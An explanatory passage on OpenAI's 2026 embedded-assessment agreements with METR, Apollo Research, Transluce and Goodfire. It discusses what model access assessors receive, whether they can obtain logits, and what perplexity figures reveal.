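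OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* on 16 November 2026. Depending on the evaluation, assessors can receive resources including model checkpoints, source code, training and evaluation data and monitoring systems, according to a list quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Logits aren't on the quoted list, but an assessor who could run their own code on a checkpoint could calculate them. Goodfire will analyse the internal workings of models, which may require data at least as sensitive as logits.

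Whether assessors can run such code depends on the detailed terms of their access. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes six people working at OpenAI for four months under "scoped rules of access". Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo on grounds of technical infeasibility, security or intellectual property. A company could cite any of these to refuse full logits. METR had proposed access to code and infrastructure comparable to an employee's, but OpenAI says METR's assessment will be narrower in scope than proposed.

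In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi argues that the agreements fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. thezvi also welcomes OpenAI's later release of data on its models' perplexity over time. Perplexity is 2 raised to the average surprisal in bits, so a company can publish it as a summary of its model's token probabilities without releasing the logits. To estimate entropy from perplexity, an auditor would need to know that the model itself wrote the text at a temperature of 1.
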